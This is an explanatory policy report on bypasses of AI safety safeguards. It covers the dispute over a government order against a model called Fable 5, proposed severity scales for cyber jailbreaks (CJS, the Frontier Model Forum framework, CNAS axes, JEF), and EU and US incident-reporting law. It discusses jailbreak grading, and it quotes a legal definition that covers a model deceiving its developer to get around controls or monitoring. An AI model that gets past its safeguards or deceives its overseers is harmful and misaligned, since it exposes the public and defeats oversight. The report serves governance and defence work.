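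CNAS proposes a standing process that could supply that scorer. CAISI and the NSA would meet AI developers every month to review whether attackers or defenders were ahead. They would also receive reports of new bypasses, reproduce them and variations on them, test them on models across the industry, and assess their severity on four measures. The government's response would depend on the result and could range from a request to fix the bypass, to identity checks on users, to cutting off public access.

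Testing the technique on other companies' models would have addressed the central dispute. If CAISI had found within a few days that weaker models could do everything the bypass unlocked, the order would have been much harder to justify. Anthropic would have had little excuse for keeping the model online if variations of the bypass had unlocked Mythos-level hacking. The government would still have needed a rule for the days before the results came in, and temporarily restricting only cyber requests would have harmed other customers far less than taking the whole model offline.

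The proposal has weaknesses. If the Washington Post's account is correct, the NSA favoured export controls before anyone reported the bypass, so developers might not accept the agency as a neutral judge. CNAS also wants the process to authorise public disclosure, which could let officials keep a researcher's finding secret for reasons unrelated to security. And officials who distrusted Anthropic, or who believed a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos, might have imposed the controls whatever a technical assessment found.

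The government might also have lacked the legal power to issue the order. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed the powers behind it for AI systems that people use over the internet. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

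Without such a process, the episode gives other vendors mixed incentives. One person familiar with the order told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would not dare to cross the White House. Fear of doing so may lead vendors to report bypasses to officials sooner. But a vendor that expects to lose a product over a minor finding also has more reason to keep outside testers under strict confidentiality agreements. A researcher who wants a bypass fixed may hesitate to report it if defenders could lose a tool they use as a result.

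## How the severity of a bypass is graded

Anthropic and the US government had no agreed way to measure how serious Amazon's bypass was. Customers who read a vendor's list of bypasses have the same problem. One vendor may call a bypass "high" because it works on many kinds of request, while another calls a similar one "low" because the answers it produces are already on the internet.

Developers need a common scale too, to decide which bypasses to fix first, because they will never fix them all. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can resist every attack, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*

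### What CVSS does for software

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each software flaw a score from 0 to 10. According to ProperSky, a technology vendor, scores below 4 are low, those from 4 to 6.9 are medium, those from 7 to 8.9 are high, and anything above that is critical. Dark Reading's *How Risky Is the Log4J Vulnerability?* explains that the score reflects a flaw's impact and how easily attackers can exploit it, so that security staff can set priorities.

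In December 2021, researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool that many Java applications use. NIST gave it the maximum score of 10 (Beraud, 2024). A manager who had never heard of the tool could tell from that score that the problem was urgent.

Resilient Cyber criticises CVSS scores for leaving out whether attackers are using a flaw, whether they can reach the affected machine and what that machine does for the business. It cites research finding that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone is no better than choosing at random. A separate score, EPSS, estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days. Resilient Cyber says using EPSS can give organisations the same protection with about an eighth of the repair work. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing its repair requirements on CVSS and now uses a decision procedure that includes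 the circumstances.

### The draft CJS scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for bypasses of cyber safeguards, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). A grader scores a bypass on four axes and adds the scores to get a level: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

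| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would have severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
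| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise with language models. If a specialist needs two days of prompting to make a model find flaws that no other tool can, the bypass scores high on gain and low on ease. Unreliable output lowers the gain. If only five of the 50 flaws a model lists are real, the attacker still needs an expert's judgement to pick them out.

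If a bypass has a capability gain of zero, scoring stops and it gets CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Google and OpenAI have similar rules in their bounty programs, which exclude information that is easy to find elsewhere.

The total sets a minimum level, which the grader may raise but not lower. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- One output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.
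- No fix will be available soon.
- The bypass does much more damage in combination with others that are still open.

Anthropic considers a bypass more concerning if it has no fix. Under Transluce's disclosure policy, the lack of a fix can exempt a bypass from the 60-day deadline for publication.

The draft may underrate bypasses that mainly help beginners. Anthropic reserves the highest gain scores for output that is useful to experts, but a bypass that turned thousands of beginners into competent attackers could do more harm than one that saved a few experts some time. By SecurityBrief New Zealand's reading, the draft also counts a large reduction in the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task requires. That would cover some of these cases, though a grader would still have to decide how much weight to give them.

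### The same behaviour at two dates

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how a rating depends on the tools available at the time. In each of its three imagined cases, a bypass lets a model discover the flaw. Two cases take place in December 2021, when no other tool or model can find it, and both get a higher rating than the third, which involves a present-day model. Log4Shell is now public and every scanner detects it, so the third bypass has a capability gain of zero and gets CJS-0.

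Log4Shell itself is still dangerous. Risk Based Prioritization's *Applied* reports that in February 2024, more than two years after the flaw was disclosed, its EPSS score gave a nearly 98 per cent chance of exploitation within 30 days. Unlike CVSS and EPSS, which grade the software flaw, CJS grades how much a bypassed model adds to what attackers can already do.

A CJS rating therefore needs a date. It can also fall even though attackers have more help than before, as when a competitor releases a model that finds the same flaws and has almost no safeguards. If a technique works on five companies' models, each company could say that the other four already give attackers the same capability. Graders could prevent this by comparing a bypassed model only with what other models do while their safeguards are working.

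Under the zero-gain rule, Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 would get CJS-0 if Anthropic is right about what weaker models can do.

### A later version from the industry

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers cyber bypasses. Tom's Hardware called the framework "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, but could not confirm that Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, had helped write it.

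Graders using the Forum's framework give each bypass four scores from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The scores are combined into a rating from low to critical. The capability gain score sets upper and lower limits on that rating, so a bypass that offers nothing new cannot be rated serious just because it is easy to use.

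Tom's Hardware gives the example of a bypass that gets a model to knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Criminals already sell that service, so the gain is zero unless the model does it better. The developer should still deal with a bypass that has zero gain, but its ordinary policies and security ratings should be enough.

A bypass gets the top score for gain if it leaves the model about as capable of cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's bypasses of GPT-5.6 would probably qualify, because they seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. To get the top score for scope, a bypass must work without redesign in at least two unrelated kinds of attack, such as finding flaws and writing malware.

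### CNAS's four axes

CNAS proposed a different set of axes in June, as part of its plan for government review of bypasses:

- **Universality** is whether the bypass works for a single prompt, for many in one domain or across several domains.
- **Depth** is whether it works for one exchange, a longer conversation or a long task in which the model acts by itself.
- **Unlocks** is how dangerous the resulting content is, from minor or already available help to severe harms otherwise out of reach.
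- **Diffusion** is how many people can obtain or reproduce the bypass, from one sophisticated team to anyone who reads a published prompt.

CNAS's universality axis resembles breadth in CJS, its unlocks axis resembles capability gain, and its diffusion axis covers much of discoverability. CJS has no direct counterpart to CNAS's depth axis. The AI Security Institute extended its bypass of Fable 5 in stages, from single questions to longer tasks. The depth axis would record each stage, but a CJS grader would have to reflect the progress in the scores for capability gain or breadth. CNAS also covers biology and other domains, while CJS covers only cyber.

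The two systems can rank the same pair of bypasses in opposite orders. Suppose one bypass is public and works across several domains and on long tasks, but unlocks only what free tools can already do. Another is secret, narrow and limited to single questions, but it produces better answers than any available tool.

| | Public, broad bypass that adds nothing new | Secret, narrow bypass with expert-level answers |
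|---|---|---|
| CJS capability gain | Zero, so scoring stops | High |
| CJS result | CJS-0 | Depends on the total, and the grader may raise it |
| CNAS universality | High | Low |
| CNAS depth | High | Low |
| CNAS unlocks | Low | High |
| CNAS diffusion | High | Low |

Under CJS, the secret bypass is more serious. CNAS doesn't specify how to combine its four axes. An official who weighted them equally would rate the public bypass as more serious because it is high on three of them. An official who cared mainly about what a bypass unlocks would agree with Anthropic. Until CNAS or the government sets the weights, two officials could assess the same bypass honestly and recommend very different responses.

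### How publication changes the rating

Publishing a working method can raise a bypass's rating even if the model hasn't changed, because discoverability counts towards the CJS total. The same is true under the Forum's framework, where ease of discovery gets the top score of 3 once anyone can look the technique up.

Publishing a bypass increases the danger. In the earlier worked example, it multiplied the daily harm by nine. If each CJS level were three times as serious as the one below, that increase would equal two levels. A developer deciding which of two bypasses to fix first should know if one of them is already on social media.

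But the rating then mixes the quality of the safeguard with the conduct of the person who tested it. Suppose two researchers find the same bypass, and one reports it privately while the other posts it. The posted bypass may get the higher rating, even though the safeguard failed in the same way both times. If a bounty paid by CJS level, the researcher who posted it could earn more. The vendor could also blame that researcher for a "critical" bypass that it would have called "medium" if she had not posted it.

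Anthropic gives a discoverability score of 0 to a technique that takes months of specialist work "and/or which is kept confidential by a trusted reporter". Read literally, a technique that anyone could find in an hour would score 0 if its reporter kept it confidential, even though Anthropic also wants techniques that easy to find to get a full score. A vendor could therefore make its record look better by requiring every tester to sign a confidentiality agreement, and could publish lower ratings than a more open competitor with equally good safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum avoids this problem by reserving the lowest score for techniques that take a great deal of computing, privileged access or special infrastructure to find.

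Earlier scoring systems for software vulnerabilities offer only a partial precedent. ProperSky lists the maturity of exploit code among the factors that affect a CVSS score, so publishing a working exploit can change the score. Resilient Cyber, however, criticizes CVSS for giving too little weight to what attackers are doing. EPSS addresses that criticism with a separate score for the likelihood of exploitation, so a security team can look at the severity of a vulnerability such as Log4Shell separately from its chance of being exploited.

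Another score for bypasses leaves publicity out altogether. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI, created the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF) before Anthropic drafted CJS, and 0DIN uses it to sort hundreds of submissions a month. The formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* is:

JEF = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.30 × share of subjects on which the technique works + 0.30 × average quality of the output)

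In 0DIN's example, a technique affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and produces output of 80 per cent quality. The technique scores 6.95, and posting it online would not change the score. JEF also gives a higher score to a technique that works on several vendors' models. Under CJS, by contrast, each of those vendors could argue for a lower score because the others' models are vulnerable too.

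The best solution is probably to publish severity and exposure separately, each with a date. An entry might list a bypass as high in severity and not public as of 1 March. A developer could use both to decide how fast to act. Customers could use severity alone to compare safeguards, and bounty programs could use it to set rewards.

### Who should grade

The vendor can usually grade a bypass fastest, because it has the report, the model and the safeguards. It also has the most to lose from a high rating. Outside testers already complain about private grading. Anthropic's rule against lowering a rating doesn't remove this conflict of interest, since a vendor that wants a low rating can get one by giving low scores on the four axes, and a zero for capability gain is enough by itself.

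Resilient Cyber also argues that a scale maintained by the companies whose models it grades will lack credibility. It would prefer that an industry body maintain the scale, such as the Cloud Security Alliance or OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks. OWASP is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System, then at version 0.8, which also covers problems such as poisoned training data. The article's author has a stake in the argument because he is a founding member of that project. The founders also include representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NIST and the National Security Agency (NSA), so moving the scale to OWASP would reduce the vendors' influence but not remove it.

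Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* similarly complains that Anthropic is trying to write rules for the whole industry. Techzine still agrees with Anthropic that Amazon's bypass was minor at most, but admits that it knows few of the details.

NIST set a precedent for government grading when it scored Log4Shell, a flaw in software it didn't make or sell. Under CNAS's plan, CAISI and the NSA would grade bypasses. The strongest reason to involve them is that measuring capability gain requires trying the same tasks on competing models, and a vendor's tests of its competitors will always look self-serving. But officials can have their own motives, as the disputed order against Fable 5 showed.

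The vendor could reasonably publish provisional scores on all four axes within days, with a reason for each. An independent tester would then check the capability gain score, since it can cancel the other three. If the tester disagreed, it would publish its own score so that customers could at least see the difference.

Customers also have to judge how serious a bypass is for their own systems. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft says companies should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, and not by the technique alone. The same bypass is more serious for the bookseller if its assistant can issue refunds. Resilient Cyber doubts that most organisations will adjust severity ratings for their own systems, because most never did so with CVSS scores.

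### Who uses the scale

No company appears to have publicly adopted or rejected CJS by late 2026. Amazon, Microsoft and Google worked on the draft with Anthropic, but that doesn't commit them to using it. The closest thing to practical use is Anthropic's own reporting channel for Fable 5. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, presents the scale as Anthropic's way of measuring bypasses reported through that channel.

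The Forum's framework may replace CJS before anyone adopts CJS. The Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), listed six member companies in testimony to Congress: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic had not named Meta or OpenAI among the partners for its draft, so more companies could adopt the Forum's version. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on version 1.0 in the meantime. Meserole's list doesn't include SpaceXAI or Moonshot, although outside testers have reported bypasses of both companies' models.

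## What the law requires vendors to report

As of December 2026, no AI law in the European Union, California, New York or Illinois clearly requires a vendor to report a known bypass that hasn't yet caused harm. A severity score can help a vendor decide how urgently to act, but it doesn't oblige the vendor to tell anyone about the bypass.

The main reason is that these laws require companies to report incidents. Longpre and colleagues define an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or policy violations, whereas a flaw may not have hurt anyone yet. A bypass that only a researcher has used is a flaw, even if it could become very dangerous.

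### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. Their providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, which include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights, so a bypass with no such result doesn't qualify.

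Article 55 also requires these providers to test their models against attack and reduce systemic risks. A provider may therefore break the law by ignoring a dangerous bypass, even though it had no duty to report the bypass. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to demand information, inspect models and order recalls since 2 August 2026. A provider has to answer if the AI Office asks about known bypasses.

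Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, to report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities. They normally have 15 days to report, but only 10 days for a death and two for a widespread breach of rights or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 73 will probably have little practical effect for now, because the EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

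The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives providers a way to show that they comply with Article 55. Signing is optional. Meta refused to sign in 2025, but Article 55 applies to its models if they pose systemic risk.

Under Commitment 9 of the Safety and Security chapter, signatories send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on how severe the incident is. They then send updates every four weeks until they resolve it, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, as the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) explains. The report covers the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause. Signatories also have to look for incidents in press reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report them, so not having received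 a direct report would be a weak excuse for missing an attack.

Another part of the chapter may apply to a bypass before anyone is hurt. Signatories give the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards, and they must update it if they have reason to believe their case for the model's safety no longer holds. A universal bypass that lets users get weapons advice could meet that test, but a narrow one almost certainly wouldn't. But the provider makes this judgement first, and the public doesn't automatically see the full report.

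### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, meaning hardware and software sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available. The reports go to a national cyber response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

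This law requires vendors to report a flaw when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system without the owner's permission, even if no one has been harmed. A vendor has to settle three points to decide whether the law covers a bypass of an AI safeguard.

The first is whether the assistant is a product. An app that customers install generally counts as one, together with the remote processing its maker designed for it, but a service that people use only through a website generally doesn't. When the same model is available through an app and in a browser, only the app may be clearly covered.

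The bypass must also be a vulnerability, which the Act defines as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. A bypass that makes an assistant leak a customer's files clearly meets this definition, but one that produces weapons advice meets it less clearly, because the attacker has harmed no computer system and the software has otherwise worked normally. Vendors' bounty rules differ on whether a jailbreak is a security flaw, and the answer could determine whether a vendor is legally required to report it.

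Finally, the bypass must be actively exploited. A researcher who tests a bypass in good faith is not a malicious actor, so the finding alone doesn't trigger the 24-hour reporting deadline. Suppose a thief uses the bypass to get refunds from the bookseller's assistant. If the assistant is part of a covered product, its maker probably has to report the bypass, even if the bookseller cancelled every payment in time.

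The manufacturer must also inform affected users of an exploited vulnerability and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. None of the AI laws discussed here gives customers a comparable right to hear about a particular bypass.

### California, New York and Illinois

Of the three state laws, only California's is in force in December 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its current text comes from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which became law on 27 March, according to LegiPlex's *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a government technology supplier.

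All three apply to frontier developers, companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They also share a definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
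- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last kind can occur without physical harm or large losses, and it involves a model deceiving its developer. When a person tricks a model into giving a forbidden answer, the model hasn't deceived its developer.

The threshold for catastrophic risk is also very high. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. If a criminal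 personally directed a bypassed model through each step of a billion-dollar cyberattack, the developer could argue that the attack fell outside the definition because it had human oversight.

The definition excludes information that is already public in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", so a developer can't avoid these state laws by pointing to a competitor's equally dangerous model. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, by contrast, gives a bypass the lowest rating if other AI models can do what the bypassed model can.

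Based on what Anthropic and Amazon have described, Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 would not have been reportable under any of the three definitions, because it is not known to have harmed anyone.

#### How the deadlines would work

Suppose all three laws are in force and a developer confirms on 1 March 2027 that a universal bypass gets its model to give detailed chemical weapons advice. It knows of no misuse, so it does not have to file an incident report with any of the states or the AI Office. On 10 March it learns that an attacker used the advice and killed one person. The incident is now reportable in the EU, and the Code allows 10 days to report a death, so a signatory's first report is due by 20 March. One death apparently does not meet the states' threshold of more than 50 people.

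If the attack had also seriously injured 60 people, the developer would have to report it to New York and Illinois within 72 hours, by 13 March, and to California within 15 days, by 25 March. The 72 hours begin when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and the 15 days begin when it discovers the incident.

All three states shorten the limit to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must then report it to a suitable authority, such as the police. But the event must already be a critical safety incident, so an unused bypass doesn't trigger this duty either, even if the developer expects someone to use it tomorrow.

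#### What developers must publish

Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. A system card can serve as this report. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. In Illinois, these summaries must be machine-readable.

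If a severe bypass found before release changed the results of the risk assessment, it could therefore affect what the developer has to publish. The same bypass found a week after release wouldn't require a new report until the developer released another model or substantially modified this one. Outsiders find most of their bypasses after release, when they can first use the model.

Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A developer could therefore withhold how a bypass works while acknowledging that it had withheld something. It could also remove the bypass's success rate if it could argue that the figure would help attackers.

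The Illinois General Assembly added a check on such decisions. From 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither California nor New York requires this, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The auditor can read the unredacted documents, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

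The audit covers whether the developer complied with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure. An auditor doesn't have to try to break the safeguards, and a developer could pass while knowing of several unfixed bypasses. But an auditor who compares the full risk assessment with the published one would be well placed to notice a serious bypass that appears only in the full version.

#### Penalties and possible changes

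California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In all three states, only large developers face these penalties, although smaller frontier developers must also report incidents. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

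New York could expand its reporting requirements without a new statute. Its act lets the responsible office, part of the Department of Financial Services, consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would make AI safer and more transparent. The office could use this power to ask for reports of severe bypasses, though a developer might challenge such a rule for exceeding the legislature's definition of an incident.

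Congress could also override some of these laws. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June 2026 that a bipartisan discussion draft would temporarily override certain state AI laws. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, describes New York's separate standard as in tension with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal law.

### The federal clearinghouse and voluntary promises

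President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is the nearest federal measure. Section 2(d) directs the Treasury to work with the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Cyber Director to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily.

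The clearinghouse's tasks are to coordinate scanning for software vulnerabilities, find and confirm them, and set priorities for repairing them and distributing patches. AI models can now find flaws in ordinary programs faster than maintainers can fix them, so without coordination, several companies could scan the same program and swamp its maintainers with reports.

The order doesn't mention bypasses of AI safeguards. Officials might read "software vulnerabilities" broadly enough to include them, but distributing patches does little for a hosted model that only its developer can change. Anthropic also treated software vulnerabilities and bypasses separately in its promises to the government. A vendor that wants to tell the government about a bypass would therefore probably go directly to officials it knows, such as the testers at CAISI.

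Section 3 of the order also lets developers voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Officials could find bypasses during that time. The section expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release, and developers can decline without breaking any rule.

A voluntary promise can become enforceable if a developer includes it in its framework for managing catastrophic risk. All three states require large developers to publish such a framework and face penalties if they don't follow it, though Illinois's requirement doesn't start until 2028. If a developer's framework said it would notify officials of every universal bypass within three days, a state attorney general could seek a penalty when it failed to do so, but not if the promise appeared only in a blog post. This gives cautious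 lawyers a reason to keep precise deadlines out of the framework, so customers should check which of a vendor's promises appear there.

### When a safety claim becomes deceptive

A vendor with no duty to report a bypass can still break the law by making claims that conflict with what it knows. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a claim or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead people who act reasonably and matters to their decisions.

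If the bookseller's developer advertises that its assistant "never reveals an ending" after its own staff have confirmed that a bypass gets spoilers in 130 of 200 attempts, the claim is false. If the developer advertises that "testers found no way past our spoiler safeguard" without disclosing that they tested only an older version, the claim may be true but still mislead customers. A deception case is much weaker if the developer makes no claim about spoilers.

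The FTC's 2016 case against the router maker ASUS is a close precedent. ASUS had advertised that its routers could protect computers from unauthorised access and hacking. The FTC alleged that the routers had serious flaws, and that ASUS did not fix them promptly or warn customers about them. Attackers used such flaws to reach more than 12,900 customers' storage devices. ASUS settled, and agreed to tell customers about security updates and to accept independent audits for 20 years.

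In 2016, while the FTC was investigating an earlier data breach at Uber, intruders stole personal data from the company again. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty programme and didn't disclose the breach for about a year. A revised settlement in 2018 required Uber to keep certain bounty reports and tell the FTC about some future breaches. Paying for a finding under a confidentiality agreement is usually legitimate, but it doesn't entitle a company to mislead a regulator. Because Uber's intruders had stolen real data, the case doesn't show that a vendor must disclose a bypass that only a tester has used.

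The FTC can sometimes act against a company for not disclosing a known hazard. International Harvester knew that some of its tractors could spray hot fuel when an operator opened the tank, but for years it gave owners no adequate warning. In 1984 the FTC found this silence unfair, though not deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Silence about a bypass that exposes customers' private records could meet this test. The test would be harder to apply to a bypass that produces weapons advice, because most of the victims wouldn't be the vendor's customers and the vendor could argue that publicity would help attackers.

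The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It usually obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. The three state AI laws directly prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and large developers face the penalties described above. The laws exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. That defence would be difficult if records showed that senior staff had read a report of a severe universal bypass.

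These rules inadvertently discourage vendors from publishing detailed claims, because such claims give regulators more to check. The problem is smaller for large developers, because the required transparency reports make them publish at least some claims.

### Confidential reports and public ones

All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests. The California Legislature said that making the reports public could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". Officials may share them with other parts of government, but the public gets only an annual report with anonymised, combined figures, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

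Confidential reports give officials the details they need to test a bypass on other companies' models or ask why a vendor took three months to fix it. Confidentiality keeps those details from attackers unless a report leaks, but it also leaves customers without useful information. If Illinois received a report in January 2027, the public might see it only as part of a total published almost two years later. Anonymity will also be hard to preserve while so few companies train frontier models, so officials may have to omit most of the detail.

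A public notice lets customers take precautions immediately. Most of the danger of publication comes from the working bypass method, so a vendor could give the method to the regulator alone and tell the public only the bypass's severity and the status of the fix.

Even a confidential report carries some risk. When the EU was drafting the Cyber Resilience Act, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that early reports would give many government bodies details of unrepaired flaws, which thieves could steal or the governments could use for spying. The final law lets the receiving authority delay passing a report on for justified security reasons, and reports of working AI bypasses would need at least as much protection.

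**Punishing candid reports discourages them.** Suppose a suspension would cost a vendor $50 million. If officials suspend a product after 10 per cent of candid reports, reporting a severe bypass has an expected cost of $5 million. If the vendor conceals the bypass, it faces a 20 per cent chance of discovery and then an 80 per cent chance of suspension, for an expected cost of $8 million, so reporting is cheaper. But if officials suspended products after 30 per cent of candid reports, the expected cost of reporting would rise to $15 million, and concealment would be cheaper. A $1 million penalty for failing to report would add only $200,000 to the expected cost of concealment, because the vendor would pay it only if the bypass were discovered.

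These numbers are invented, but the Fable 5 shutdown gave vendors a real example of what a reported bypass can cost.

To reassure companies, the Commission has said that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this with the EU's data breach rules, under which a report doesn't automatically lead to sanctions, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. None of the three state laws promises that officials won't use a report against the developer that sent it.

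American aviation has a stronger form of protection. Pilots and other staff send confidential safety reports to NASA, which removes their names and publishes many of the accounts. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly, but not for crimes or accidents. A similar scheme for bypasses could protect vendors that report quickly and start work on a fix, but still allow punishment of those that lie or leave the bypass in place. Removing names would protect AI vendors less, because the reports would come from a handful of companies rather than thousands of people.

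Authorities may also learn of a bypass from a developer's employees. In California and Illinois, frontier developers may not stop staff who handle critical safety risks from telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. This would probably protect such an employee who reported that managers were hiding a bypass that unlocked weapons advice. The protection covers only employees, so an outside tester bound by a confidentiality agreement could not rely on it.

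### Must a vendor report a bypass that has caused no harm?

The table gives each law's position in December 2026. The third column lists recipients and deadlines for the reports each measure does cover, such as those on serious incidents.

| Law or measure | Must the vendor report the bypass? | Who receives a report, and how fast? | Does the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | No, only serious incidents | AI Office, without undue delay | Not automatically |
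| EU AI Act, Article 73 (main high-risk rules postponed) | No, only serious incidents | National authorities, within 2 to 15 days | Not automatically |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Not as an incident, but a severe bypass may require an updated model report | AI Office, within 2 to 15 days for incidents | Not automatically |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act (reporting duties in force) | No, unless attackers are exploiting it and it counts as a vulnerability in a covered product | National response team and ENISA, within 24 hours | Affected users must be told |
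| California SB 53 (in force) | No | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovering an incident | Only in anonymised annual figures |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | No, though the state could add requirements | Office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Only in anonymised annual figures |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | No | Emergency management agency and attorney general, within 72 hours | Only in anonymised annual figures |
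| US executive order, section 2(d) (voluntary) | No, and it covers software vulnerabilities | The clearinghouse, with no deadline for companies | No requirement |
| FTC Act, Section 5 (in force) | No, but the vendor's claims must not mislead | No routine report | Only if the vendor corrects its claims or the FTC acts |
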